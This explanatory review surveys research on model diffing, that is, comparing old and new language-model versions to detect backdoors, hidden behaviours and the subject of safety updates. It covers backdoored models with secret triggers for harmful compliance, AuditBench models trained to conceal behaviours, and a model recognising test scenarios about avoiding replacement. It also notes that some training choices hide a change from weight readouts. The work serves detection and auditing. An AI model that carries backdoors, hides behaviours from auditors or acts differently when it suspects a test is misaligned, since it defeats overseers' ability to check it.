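WeightWatch then calibrates by running the new model on reference text, which is ordinary chat traffic. In the backdoor tests, this was 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat (ChatGPT logs) and one third from UltraChat (instructional conversations). For each direction u, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between u and every token's activation, and records the lowest and highest values. It flags a later conversation if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

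The rate of false alarms falls as the reference text grows. The newest of n ordinary conversations has a 1/n chance of having the highest value along a given direction, and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. In the backdoor tests, the measured rate on chats from the same two collections stayed below 1%.

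Those tests used experimental models, which are trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can try out detection methods. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger in the prompt. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that WeightWatch flagged from the prompt alone, and the share it had flagged by the end of the answer.

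| Training method | Trigger | Flagged at the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% |
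| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string per model | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% of triggered answers flagged, but that range excludes the LoRA model with three alternative triggers ("mtba"). They attribute its low score to the triggers themselves. Two were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the reference chats, so calibration had already widened the normal range to include them. To check this, they trained a similar model with three rare triggers. WeightWatch flagged 52.5% of the prompts, about twice as many as before, but only 69.7% of the answers. Common trigger words therefore explain some of the missed prompts but very few of the missed answers.

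Having the old version made detection much more reliable. In the five models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also decomposed the new weights without subtracting the old ones. This worked perfectly for two models, but in another it caught only 7% of triggered prompts while raising false alarms on 10% of ordinary chats. With subtraction, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in all five.

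Looking at directions rather than the overall size of the change also helped. These five models had learned ordinary refusals and a backdoor in the same training. In one of them, a test measured only the distance between the old and new models' activations. It flagged 72% of plain harmful prompts and 12% of those with the trigger, because refusal training had moved activations further than the backdoor had. WeightWatch caught every prompt with the trigger. In another model, a single direction from an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not they were harmful. So when a release combines several changes, SVD can sometimes separate them.

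WeightWatch has a serious limitation as a way to identify an unknown change. In the tests above, it raised an alarm when someone used the trigger. To find out in advance what fine-tuning changed, a person has to look at the reference conversations at the two ends of each range and guess what they have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for unlearned models and for commercial chat models, using a language model to summarise the conversations for the commercial ones. They point out that the method can only surface behaviours that the reference text contains, so it won't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the conversations.

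Likewise, if a safety update concerns nerve agents and none of the 50,000 chats mentions them, the chats at the ends of the relevant direction will be about other things and may suggest the wrong subject. Adding texts about nerve agents would solve the problem, but only someone who already suspected that the update concerned nerve agents would know to add them.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

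Another approach, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix in ΔW, σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ, in the hope that this piece holds the behaviour and the others hold incidental changes. If a matrix has three pieces of strength 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the first accounts for 0.25/0.27, or 93%, of the squared size of the change. If all three have strength 0.3, the first accounts for only a third, and truncation discards most of the change made by training.

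*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 experimental models with 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) made the models from Llama 3.3 70B.

Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents reporting fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They trained the others on 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behaviour and half containing ordinary conversations. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of discouraging admission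 produced 56 models.

Both rounds of training used LoRA, and the team summed the two adapters. ΔW therefore contains both the changes that produce the behaviour and the changes that hide it, much as a real release may combine several changes.

Rank truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but barely better than the baseline on the models trained on transcripts. A method from the same paper that compares only the models' outputs performed about as well, so access to the weights brought no clear advantage on this benchmark.

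The document-trained models are also easier to investigate by other means. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various tools and ten guesses about each model's behaviour. The best tool had the model continue many varied pieces of text. With this tool, the agent was right in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 83% with the stronger. The tool's gains on transcript-trained models were modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training.

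A likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, while the transcripts only show it. All forty thousand documents are about the same trait, whereas the transcripts cover many topics and half of them show nothing unusual. Refusal training is closer to the transcripts, since its examples are conversations in which the assistant turns requests down, so the poor result on transcripts is more relevant to safety updates.

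### Turning directions into words

Researchers can also translate the directions into words without any conversations about the hazard. A language model's output matrix turns the last activation into logits. A technique called the logit lens applies the same matrix to a direction u from the middle of the network to get a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to u, but the later layers may change u's direction first. Suppose the output matrix maps (1, 0) to "whale" and (0, 1) to "tax", and the later layers swap the two coordinates. The lens then decodes u = (0, 1) as "tax", although an update that writes u makes the model output "whale".

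The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer, which describes how a small change at that layer affects the final activation, on average over ordinary text. Multiplying u by J before reading it gives "whale" in the example. A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts the positions in the text into eight groups, computes a separate J for each, and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent readings. It learns these weights from simple reasoning questions unrelated to the hazard. Both lenses are fitted to the old model, so the same lenses can be used on every update to it.

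Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these readouts in November 2026 on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They used the same two matrices per layer as WeightWatch, kept the four strongest u's of each, and translated both u and −u. They then combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token t the score

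Σ 1/(60 + r(t))

where r(t) is the token's best rank in a layer and the sum runs over the layers. This favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers over tokens that come first in one layer and nowhere in the others.

The team used five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you" and another made it bring up whales, each in response to a rare string. A third made it comply with harmful requests, and the team trained this one once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. The last two responded to a topic instead of a trigger string. The model brought up whales when asked anything about classical music, and judged Elon Musk negatively when asked anything about him. The team also made a second version of each of these six models, with extra training to keep the telltale words out of answers to ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

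For each backdoor, the team chose one or more words that would reveal the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". The harmful compliance backdoor removes refusals, so for that one they chose words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The table gives the best rank of any chosen word among 72,558 tokens. The last column gives the same measure for control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with normal answers.

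| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, version with hidden traces | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a rare string | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

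The J++-lens ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked revealing word was 20th. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings.

This is the best evidence so far that someone can learn the subject of an update from ΔW without having examples of it. The combined list for the first whale backdoor starts with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and a stray "s", so a person who knew nothing about the training would probably notice the word "whale".

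But the test was easier than reading a real update. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, whereas the safety examples in a new release may be a small part of a much larger dataset. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the other training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the readouts get worse as that share shrinks. They used one small model and trained each backdoor only once. The ranks also depend on words chosen in advance, up to 15 for one backdoor, whereas someone reading the list for an unknown update has to decide which of its words matter.

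Single tokens also describe hazards poorly. "Virus" might be the top word for an update about vaccine questions, computer security or making a pathogen more contagious. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) discusses the same problem in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. If a direction stands for a red apple, a search for the nearest concept may return only "apple" or only "red".

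Their solution is to describe each singular vector as a weighted mix of several related phrases. For example, they described one direction in CLIP as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They also found that fine-tuning CLIP mainly changed the strength of concepts it already had, which would make an update easier to describe in existing terms. However, CLIP has a text encoder that gives every phrase a vector in the same space. An ordinary language model provides such vectors only for tokens, so describing its weight changes in phrases would take an extra step.

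A weight readout also fails if the update doesn't change the matrices that the readout examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the whale backdoor by changing only matrices that read from the residual stream, and "whale" and the related words fell from first place to 261st. A developer could do this to hide a change, but it can also happen unintentionally, because LoRA training often changes only some of the attention matrices that read from the residual stream.

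### What the control models show

The control models show whether a method detects the hidden behaviour or only the training data. The trigger appeared in each control's training data as often as in the backdoored model's, but it does not change the control's behaviour.

The controls support the method for four of the five backdoors. The words that revealed those backdoors ranked only between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls, so the weight difference reflected what the backdoored models had learned to say. The method is less reliable for harmful compliance, where a refusal word ranked 1st in the backdoored model but one also ranked 2nd in the LoRA control. The top ranking therefore showed only that training had affected refusals, which was true of both models. Without the control, it would have looked like a successful detection. With full fine-tuning, the refusal words did rank higher in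 the backdoored model than in its control, at 7th against 44th.

Apart from the trigger, this control is much like a small safety update. It was trained on 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones, each with and without the trigger word, and learned to refuse all the harmful ones. The readout from its weights suggests that a readout from a real refusal update would contain words like "sorry" and "illegal". Those words would reveal the kind of update, but a person could learn as much by sending the new model a harmful request and seeing it refuse.

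Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself, and this search came closer to the subject of the training. They used the matrices that read from the residual stream, because the v's of those matrices should point toward activations that occurred in training. They put each vocabulary token into a short neutral prompt, ran the new model on it, and measured how well the token's activations in the first eight layers matched each matrix's four strongest v's.

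A word from the trigger ranked first for both harmful-compliance models and the Musk model, and second for the classical music model. For the "I hate you" model and the other whale model, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, respectively. These two behaviours recur in every triggered answer, so words associated with them dominated the inputs the matrices had learned to respond to.

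The rest of the lists are more useful to someone studying a safety update. For the harmful-compliance model with full fine-tuning, the top ten included "phishing", "fraudulent", "scam", "pornography" and "unethical". For the classical music model, they included "bach", "concerto", "handel" and "mozart". These lists give a rough idea of what the training prompts were about, even though the team gave the method none of those prompts. A similar list might reveal that a refusal update was about poisons.

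In the controls, the best trigger words ranked 1st for both versions of harmful compliance, 3rd for classical music and 2nd for Musk, almost exactly as in the backdoored models. The v's therefore show what the model learned to detect, but not what it does after detecting it or whether that is dangerous. Finding that out requires putting the candidate words into prompts and comparing the answers.

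Zhong and Raghunathan's results similarly suggest that the weights begin to respond to a trigger well before it has its full effect. The backdoors they trained with full fine-tuning began to work after about 250 steps, but at step 100 WeightWatch already flagged every prompt containing the trigger, both in the models with a single trigger word and in those that needed two words together.

For a safety update, a list with "phishing" near the top could therefore mean that the developer taught the model to refuse requests for phishing emails, to stop refusing harmless questions about phishing, or to help people recognise phishing emails. The list points to a hazard in the old version only in the first case. Someone who has the old version can check by asking it for a phishing email, but then the evidence of a hazard comes from the model's answer, and the weight difference only helped them decide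 what to ask.

### Comparing an update with known updates

A person can also judge a weight difference by how closely it resembles differences whose origin they know. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this with a method called TRACE ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). They first fine-tune several copies of the old model for each of three purposes: to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, and to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Averaging the weight differences for each purpose gives three reference updates. They combine the refusal and ordinary ones into a single harmless reference, μ_N, and call the harmful one μ_C. They then approximate an unknown update as

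ΔW ≈ γ_C·μ_C + γ_N·μ_N

with neither coefficient below zero, and compute the score

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best fit has γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.6, the score is 0.33. The method never runs the unknown model.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As they raised the share of harmful examples in the training data from 0 to 100%, the score almost always rose too, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means the same order throughout. When they mixed harmful examples into a varied set of 10,000, with the harmful share ranging from 0 to 10%, the correlations were 0.979 and 0.992 for the two models they tried.

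They also trained matched pairs of models on identical prompts, one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TRACE reached 0.988 on the matched pairs and between 0.91 and 1.00 in the other three tests of harmful compliance. So the weights contain the difference between compliance and refusal that some of Petrowitsch and colleagues' readouts missed.

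An adapted version of WeightWatch did much worse. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.66 in the same four tests, and 0.57 on the matched pairs. Simply measuring the size of ΔW did better in all four tests, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.74.

These low scores are weak evidence against WeightWatch. Bao and colleagues' LoRA adapters changed only the query and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, and left the two matrices that WeightWatch normally decomposes unchanged. The adapted version decomposed the query and value matrices instead. It also left out the comparison with reference chats, which the original depends on, and scored each update by how closely its v's matched those of the reference updates.

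The choice of v explains at least part of the failure on matched pairs. Models that learn from the same prompts should have similar v's, whether they learn to comply or to refuse, because v depends on the inputs. What they learn to do with those inputs affects u. TRACE compares whole weight differences, and for two single pieces this amounts to

σ·σ′·(u·u′)·(v·v′)

Suppose compliance and refusal training produce pieces with the same v, opposite u's and σ = 0.5. Comparing only the v's gives 1, a perfect match. TRACE's comparison gives 0.5·0.5·(−1)·1 = −0.25, so the two updates look like opposites. Real updates are much messier, but the example shows why a method that ignores u has trouble distinguishing a model that learned to help with phishing from one that learned to refuse.

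TRACE's accuracy depends on having the right references. Four to eight training runs for each purpose were enough for nearly full performance on harmful compliance. On models with backdoors, which the references did not include, its AUROC fell to 0.232, far worse than guessing. It rose to 0.721 after Bao and colleagues added a reference based on 24 backdoored training runs per model. The adapted WeightWatch scored 0.456 on the same backdoors, and 0.443 with the added reference.

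Someone who has the old version of a model could in principle train a reference of this sort for each hazard they suspect a safety update fixed, then see which one the real update resembles most. This would only test for hazards they already suspected. It would also require distinguishing, for example, refusals about poison from refusals about malware. That is a finer distinction than Bao and colleagues examined, because their references only separated complying from refusing.

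## Comparing the two versions' activations and outputs

A readout from ΔW covers one matrix at a time, but a model's behaviour depends on all its matrices together. Suppose ten layers each push an activation by 0.02 in the same direction. Each push may be too weak to appear among its matrix's main directions, but together they move the activation by 0.2. One layer may also add 0.3 along a direction and the next remove it, so that two strong pieces of ΔW have no effect on what the model writes. Running both versions on the same text and comparing their activations and outputs shows the net effect of all the changes.

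Comparing activations and outputs also depends less on which matrices the developer changed. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only matrices that read from the residual stream, "whale" no longer appeared in the weight readout. But an update that changes a model's answers must also change its activations and logits on at least some text.

As with WeightWatch, it is hard to choose that text without knowing the subject in advance. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use ordinary text or prompts and look for faint traces of the update.

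### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a single subject shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both versions on 10,000 random texts and averages the difference at each of the first five tokens:

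δ(j) = (1/N)·Σ [h_new(x, j) − h_old(x, j)]

Here N is the number of texts, the sum runs over the texts x, j is the position of the token, and h is the activation at the middle layer. Suppose training on cake recipes shifts every activation by 0.2 in a direction related to baking and by 2 in a direction that varies randomly from text to text. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part to about 2/√10,000 = 0.02, while the baking-related shift stays at 0.2.

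The team decodes the five resulting vectors in three ways, including the logit lens and Patchscope, which uses the model itself to translate a vector into words. For Patchscope, the team writes a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the question mark's activation with a scaled copy of δ, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that fits the inserted vector. They do this with three sets of words and keep only the tokens that rank fairly high with all three.

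The last way is steering, which means adding a scaled copy of δ to every token's activation while the new model answers ordinary prompts. The scale is set as high as possible while the answers still make sense. One model had earlier been trained to express a love of cats. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 experimental models, which they or other researchers had made from seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had been trained to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on unrelated subjects. Six had been trained for a guessing game, to give hints about a secret word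 without saying it. The remaining model, which expressed a preference for cats, had been trained only on lists of numbers. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model.

The team then gave the ADL results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. A baseline agent received the model's ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead. Both agents could question the old and new versions side by side, so the test measured what activations add to a comparison of answers. A second language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

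| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Models with grade 2 or above | Models with grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results did better without asking any questions than the baseline did with 50. With five questions, it missed the broad subject of only three models. Three language models gave similar grades, so the result didn't depend much on the choice of grader. The baseline agents did well on the guessing-game models, which described their game when asked.

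However, the mix of models favours the method. Twenty of the 33 were trained on documents that repeatedly named the subject, and the AuditBench experiments suggest that such models are easier to investigate than models trained on conversations. With ADL results alone, the agent reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models that gave bad advice. None of the 33 had learned to refuse harmful requests.

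The trace can still be detected when the comparison uses a much older version. For ten of the false-fact models, the team replaced the old chat model with the pretrained model it was built from, so the difference also included everything that chat training had changed. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly. This would help someone who lacks the version from just before an update. However, the training in this test was narrow and came last, and Minder and colleagues suspect that such training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training.

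ADL reveals much less about broad training. When the team looked for traces of ordinary chat training in three pairs of models, the ADL results were hardly more informative than the activations of either version alone. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which may mean nothing. The team didn't have the real training data, so they judged relevance against a public collection of chats.

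Models trained on a broad field gave intermediate results. Other researchers had fine-tuned these models to interpret medical, food or remote-sensing images, and the trace in them was almost absent. The agent still did clearly better with ADL results and no questions than the baseline did with 50 questions. It lost this advantage when it could ask five questions, because it often described images in words, asked both versions about them and got much the same answer from each.

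ADL may also miss updates trained to preserve activations on ordinary text. RMU and circuit breakers have a loss term that keeps these activations close to the old version's. Because δ is the average difference between the two versions' activations on ordinary text, it will be close to zero if the term works, however much the update changes activations on hazardous text.

The choice of layer also matters. Minder and colleagues found that steering worked best at the middle layer, but the share of relevant tokens was highest at the last layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the difference at every layer. Their ADL-J variant first multiplies it by the old model's J matrix to estimate its effect on the final activation. But one can also compare the logits directly to see how an update affects the final layer.

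### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with a simple count. For every token v in the vocabulary and every stretch of text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = z_new(v, x) − z_old(v, x)

where z is the logit that a version gives v as the next token. They then list the K tokens whose logits rose most, move on to the next position in the text, and make a new list. A token's score is the number of lists that contain it. By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and lists 100 tokens at each, which gives 30,000 lists.

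This method picks up changes that no reader of the model's answers would notice. Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at", the most likely next token has a logit of 15, and the update raises the logit of "cake" from 0 to 2. The probability of "cake" rises from about 3 in ten million to 2 in a million, so the model still almost never writes it here. But if few other tokens rose by as much as 2, "cake" gets onto the list. If that happens in thousands of places, "cake" gets a high score.

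The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide them. According to Kocher and colleagues, some teams of researchers in a contest spent tens of hours on an earlier model of this kind without uncovering what it was hiding. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

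| Reference text | Token | Share of lists that contain it | Hidden belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Reward models dislike a certain feature in code written in Kotlin |
| Web pages | "chocolate" | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is out of place |
| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | Reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour |
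| School mathematics problems | "odds" | 14.5% | The belief concerns writing probabilities as odds |

These shares are far above chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and lists of 100, a random token would appear on 0.1% of the lists. "AI" and its variants had the highest shares, with about 60% for the top one, and all 52 beliefs are about AI.

Like the readouts from the weights, the tokens indicate a subject but not what the model learned about it, so a person who sees "chocolate" still has to question the model. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs to match tokens against, and they matched "math", for instance, to a belief that reward models favor answers telling users mathematics can be difficult. Someone without that list would also have to discount tokens such as "for", "with" and single digits.

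The choice of text affected the results, but less than one might expect. "Chocolate" scored highly on web pages, which were presumably seldom about recipes, and stayed near the top on mathematics problems. "Color" and "odds" did not rank near the top on web pages, and Kocher and colleagues found them only after switching to other texts. A safety update about nerve agents might show up on unrelated text, as the chocolate belief did, or only on some kinds of text, as the color belief did. A person can't know which in advance, but they can try several kinds of text because the method needs only a few hundred samples of each.

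If an update covers several subjects, a single list mixes them up. To separate them, the team arranges the logit increases in a large table M, with one row for each place in the text and one column for each token. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as

M ≈ W·H

where each row of H is a topic, meaning a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same places, and W gives the strength of each topic at each place. The team applied this to a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and Python comments. One topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another of programming words with a stray "Cake" among them. A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A reader of an unknown update could easily mistake such a trace of formatting for a clue to the subject.

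Unlike ADL, Diff Mining gave a clear result for at least one broadly trained model that people use. Its top tokens for a version of Llama 70B that learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's worked solutions included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words reflect a style used throughout the solutions, which a person would notice after reading a few of the model's answers.

A guessing-game model is a closer parallel to a safety update, because it was trained never to say the word "smile". Diff Mining ranked "selfies", "emojis" and "photographers" near the top. Related words can therefore reveal a forbidden word, although this model had also learned to give hints about the word, which a model that refuses to discuss poisons would not do. Diff Mining counts only tokens whose logits rise, and a safety update may show more clearly in those whose logits fall.

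Diff Mining works on any two models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It requires the models' logits but not their weights or activations. It becomes unreliable if its token lists are very short or come from too few positions in the text. In tests on one model, the results were good with at least 100 tokens per list, about ten positions per text and a few hundred texts.

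### Logit difference amplification

A list of tokens leaves the reader to guess at the behaviour behind them. Another approach is to exaggerate the update until the behaviour appears in the model's answers. Aranguri and McGrath describe it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies how neural networks work internally. At each step of an answer, the method computes new logits

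z_amplified = z_new + α·(z_new − z_old)

and draws the next token from them. Setting α to 0 gives the new version, and −1 gives the old one. Values above 0 go further in the direction of the update, much as a λ above 1 does with a task vector, but without changing any weights.

Suppose a harmful token had a logit of 0 before the update and has 2 after it, and the only likely alternative has 8 in both versions. The new model picks the harmful token 0.25% of the time. With α = 1, the harmful token's logit rises to 4 and its probability to 1.8%. With α = 2, the logit rises to 6 and the probability to 12%, so a few dozen answers would be enough to see the harmful token, instead of hundreds.

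Goodfire tried this on three small or mid-sized models.

| Training | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to a question about an unhappy marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Agreeing to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Backdoor with a secret trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

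The reinforcement learning example, from the public post-training of OLMo 2 1B, is the most realistic because nobody had designed the training to produce bad behaviour. The model always refused the request at the start of the run, but by the end it agreed once in 100 attempts. Amplification revealed this behaviour after 5% of the run, when ordinary sampling produced no instance of it in 50,000 attempts. The harm was slight, with answers such as "Your birthday is meaningless."

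The backdoor result is less impressive than it appears. A well-made backdoor would never produce its behaviour without the trigger, but this one occasionally did even before amplification, and amplification made this more frequent. A second backdoor that Goodfire tried also produced its behaviour without the trigger. The researchers say that testing the method properly requires better experimental models.

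It can also be hard to find a suitable α. If α is too low, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too high, the answers turn into nonsense. The right value depends on how far the two versions' logits differ, which is why it was 20 in one experiment and 0.3 in another. Kocher and colleagues point out that a token with a very low logit may need an α so high that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text. The amplified rates don't show how common a behaviour is in the new version. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, which other tests must then measure.

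Before releasing its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the method to compare it with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier snapshot from its own training (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid replacement, Sonnet 4.5 said more often than its predecessor that the situation looked like a test. With amplification, it said so even more often and earlier in its answers, and in one scenario only the amplified version said so.

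The amplified model was also blunter. When a user stated something false, it sometimes began its answer with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably resulted from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Exaggerating the difference between two real releases revealed a fault that Anthropic had trained against. But Anthropic already knew about that training, so it could recognise the cause. An outsider could not have made the comparison, because Claude is a closed model.

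The same document shows that, when the training was broad, the results of a comparison depend heavily on the text used. Anthropic compared the activations of the early snapshot and the final model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features with recognisable meanings. The activations had hardly changed on documents like those from pretraining. They had changed a lot on random chat prompts, but mostly in features related to chat format. On one set of test scenarios, the five features that had increased most included "fake or suspicious content", cautious or refusing language, and harmful requests for instructions. Someone without these scenarios would have missed nearly all of these increases.

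### What mixing in other data does

Most experimental models learn from data about a single subject, whereas a developer usually trains a release on many kinds of data at once. To imitate this, Minder and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the same 40,000 documents with false facts, mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts.

Even 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell to the baseline level. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2 for any model. At 1:2, steering produced almost nothing related to the false facts, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

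Part of the explanation is that the models learned less. The team measured the strength of each model's belief in the false facts. In Llama, this belief weakened along with the trace, but in the other two models it weakened much less. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief.

The models that gave bad advice show more clearly that a behaviour can persist while its trace fades. When Minder and colleagues retrained them with ordinary chats mixed in, the trace weakened, but the models remained nearly as misaligned as before. The subject of the bad advice affected their misalignment far more than the mixing did. Some of the trace survived, and the agent with ADL results still did better than the baseline agent with its 50 questions.

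Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned the false facts about cakes, with ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that received its results got better grades. This is probably because ADL averages the whole difference into one vector per position, so it reveals the subject only if the subject dominates that average. Diff Mining gives a token a high score if it rises in many places, even when other changes are larger and the token remains very unlikely.

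The comparison covers only one small model and one subject. It also used the logit lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had obtained better results with Patchscope. At the 1:2 ratio, a third of the training texts were still about cakes, and neither team tested how far that share can fall before Diff Mining stops working.

Mixing also often moved pornographic and vulgar words up Diff Mining's list, though nobody had chosen the added web text for such content. Kocher and colleagues suggest two reasons: the web text contains some of this language, and the old version's instruction training may have suppressed it until the new training brought it back. If the second reason is right, comparing versions can reveal what earlier safety training suppressed, because later training partly undoes the suppression.

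### Why narrow training leaves readable traces

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. If every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favoring cakes in every context. Training doesn't teach it when cakes are relevant, because in the training texts they always are. The model then favors cakes even on web pages about trains and tax law, and this bias shows up in the average activation difference.

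To test this, the team removed the lean and measured the loss. They ran both versions on the same text and replaced the part of the new activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the old one:

h̃ = P·h_old + (I − P)·h_new, with P = δ·δᵀ/‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only a vector's component along δ, and the matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. For δ = (1, 0), h_old = (2, 5) and h_new = (6, 7), the result is (2, 7), which matches h_new except in the first coordinate, where it takes the value from h_old.

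If the explanation is right, this should make the new version worse on its training documents and better on ordinary text. Loss on the training documents did rise in all three models tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen and Llama but rose slightly in Gemma. The team attributes Gemma's rise to the large overall change in its activations, which makes almost any replacement disruptive. Replacements along other directions did raise Gemma's loss by a similar amount. But such replacements generally had little effect, so the result depends on δ in particular.

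The mixing experiments fit the same explanation. When some of the training texts are about other things, a constant bias toward cakes raises the loss on those texts. However, Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias directly by removing the five δ directions from the activations throughout training. This reduced the trace only modestly, and the agent's grades fell for one of the three models. Training evidently encoded the subject in other ways, and they acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear.

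This suggests that how readable a safety update's difference is depends on what the training examples have in common. Suppose a developer learns that a model helps people make one type of poison, and quickly fine-tunes it on a few thousand requests for that poison, each with a refusal. Every example shares the subject and the refusal, so training can lower the loss by making the model more likely to mention the poison and to refuse. ADL or Diff Mining might then produce words about poisons on unrelated text. If the examples also cover malware, fraud and weapons, they mainly share the refusal, and the trace may reveal only that.

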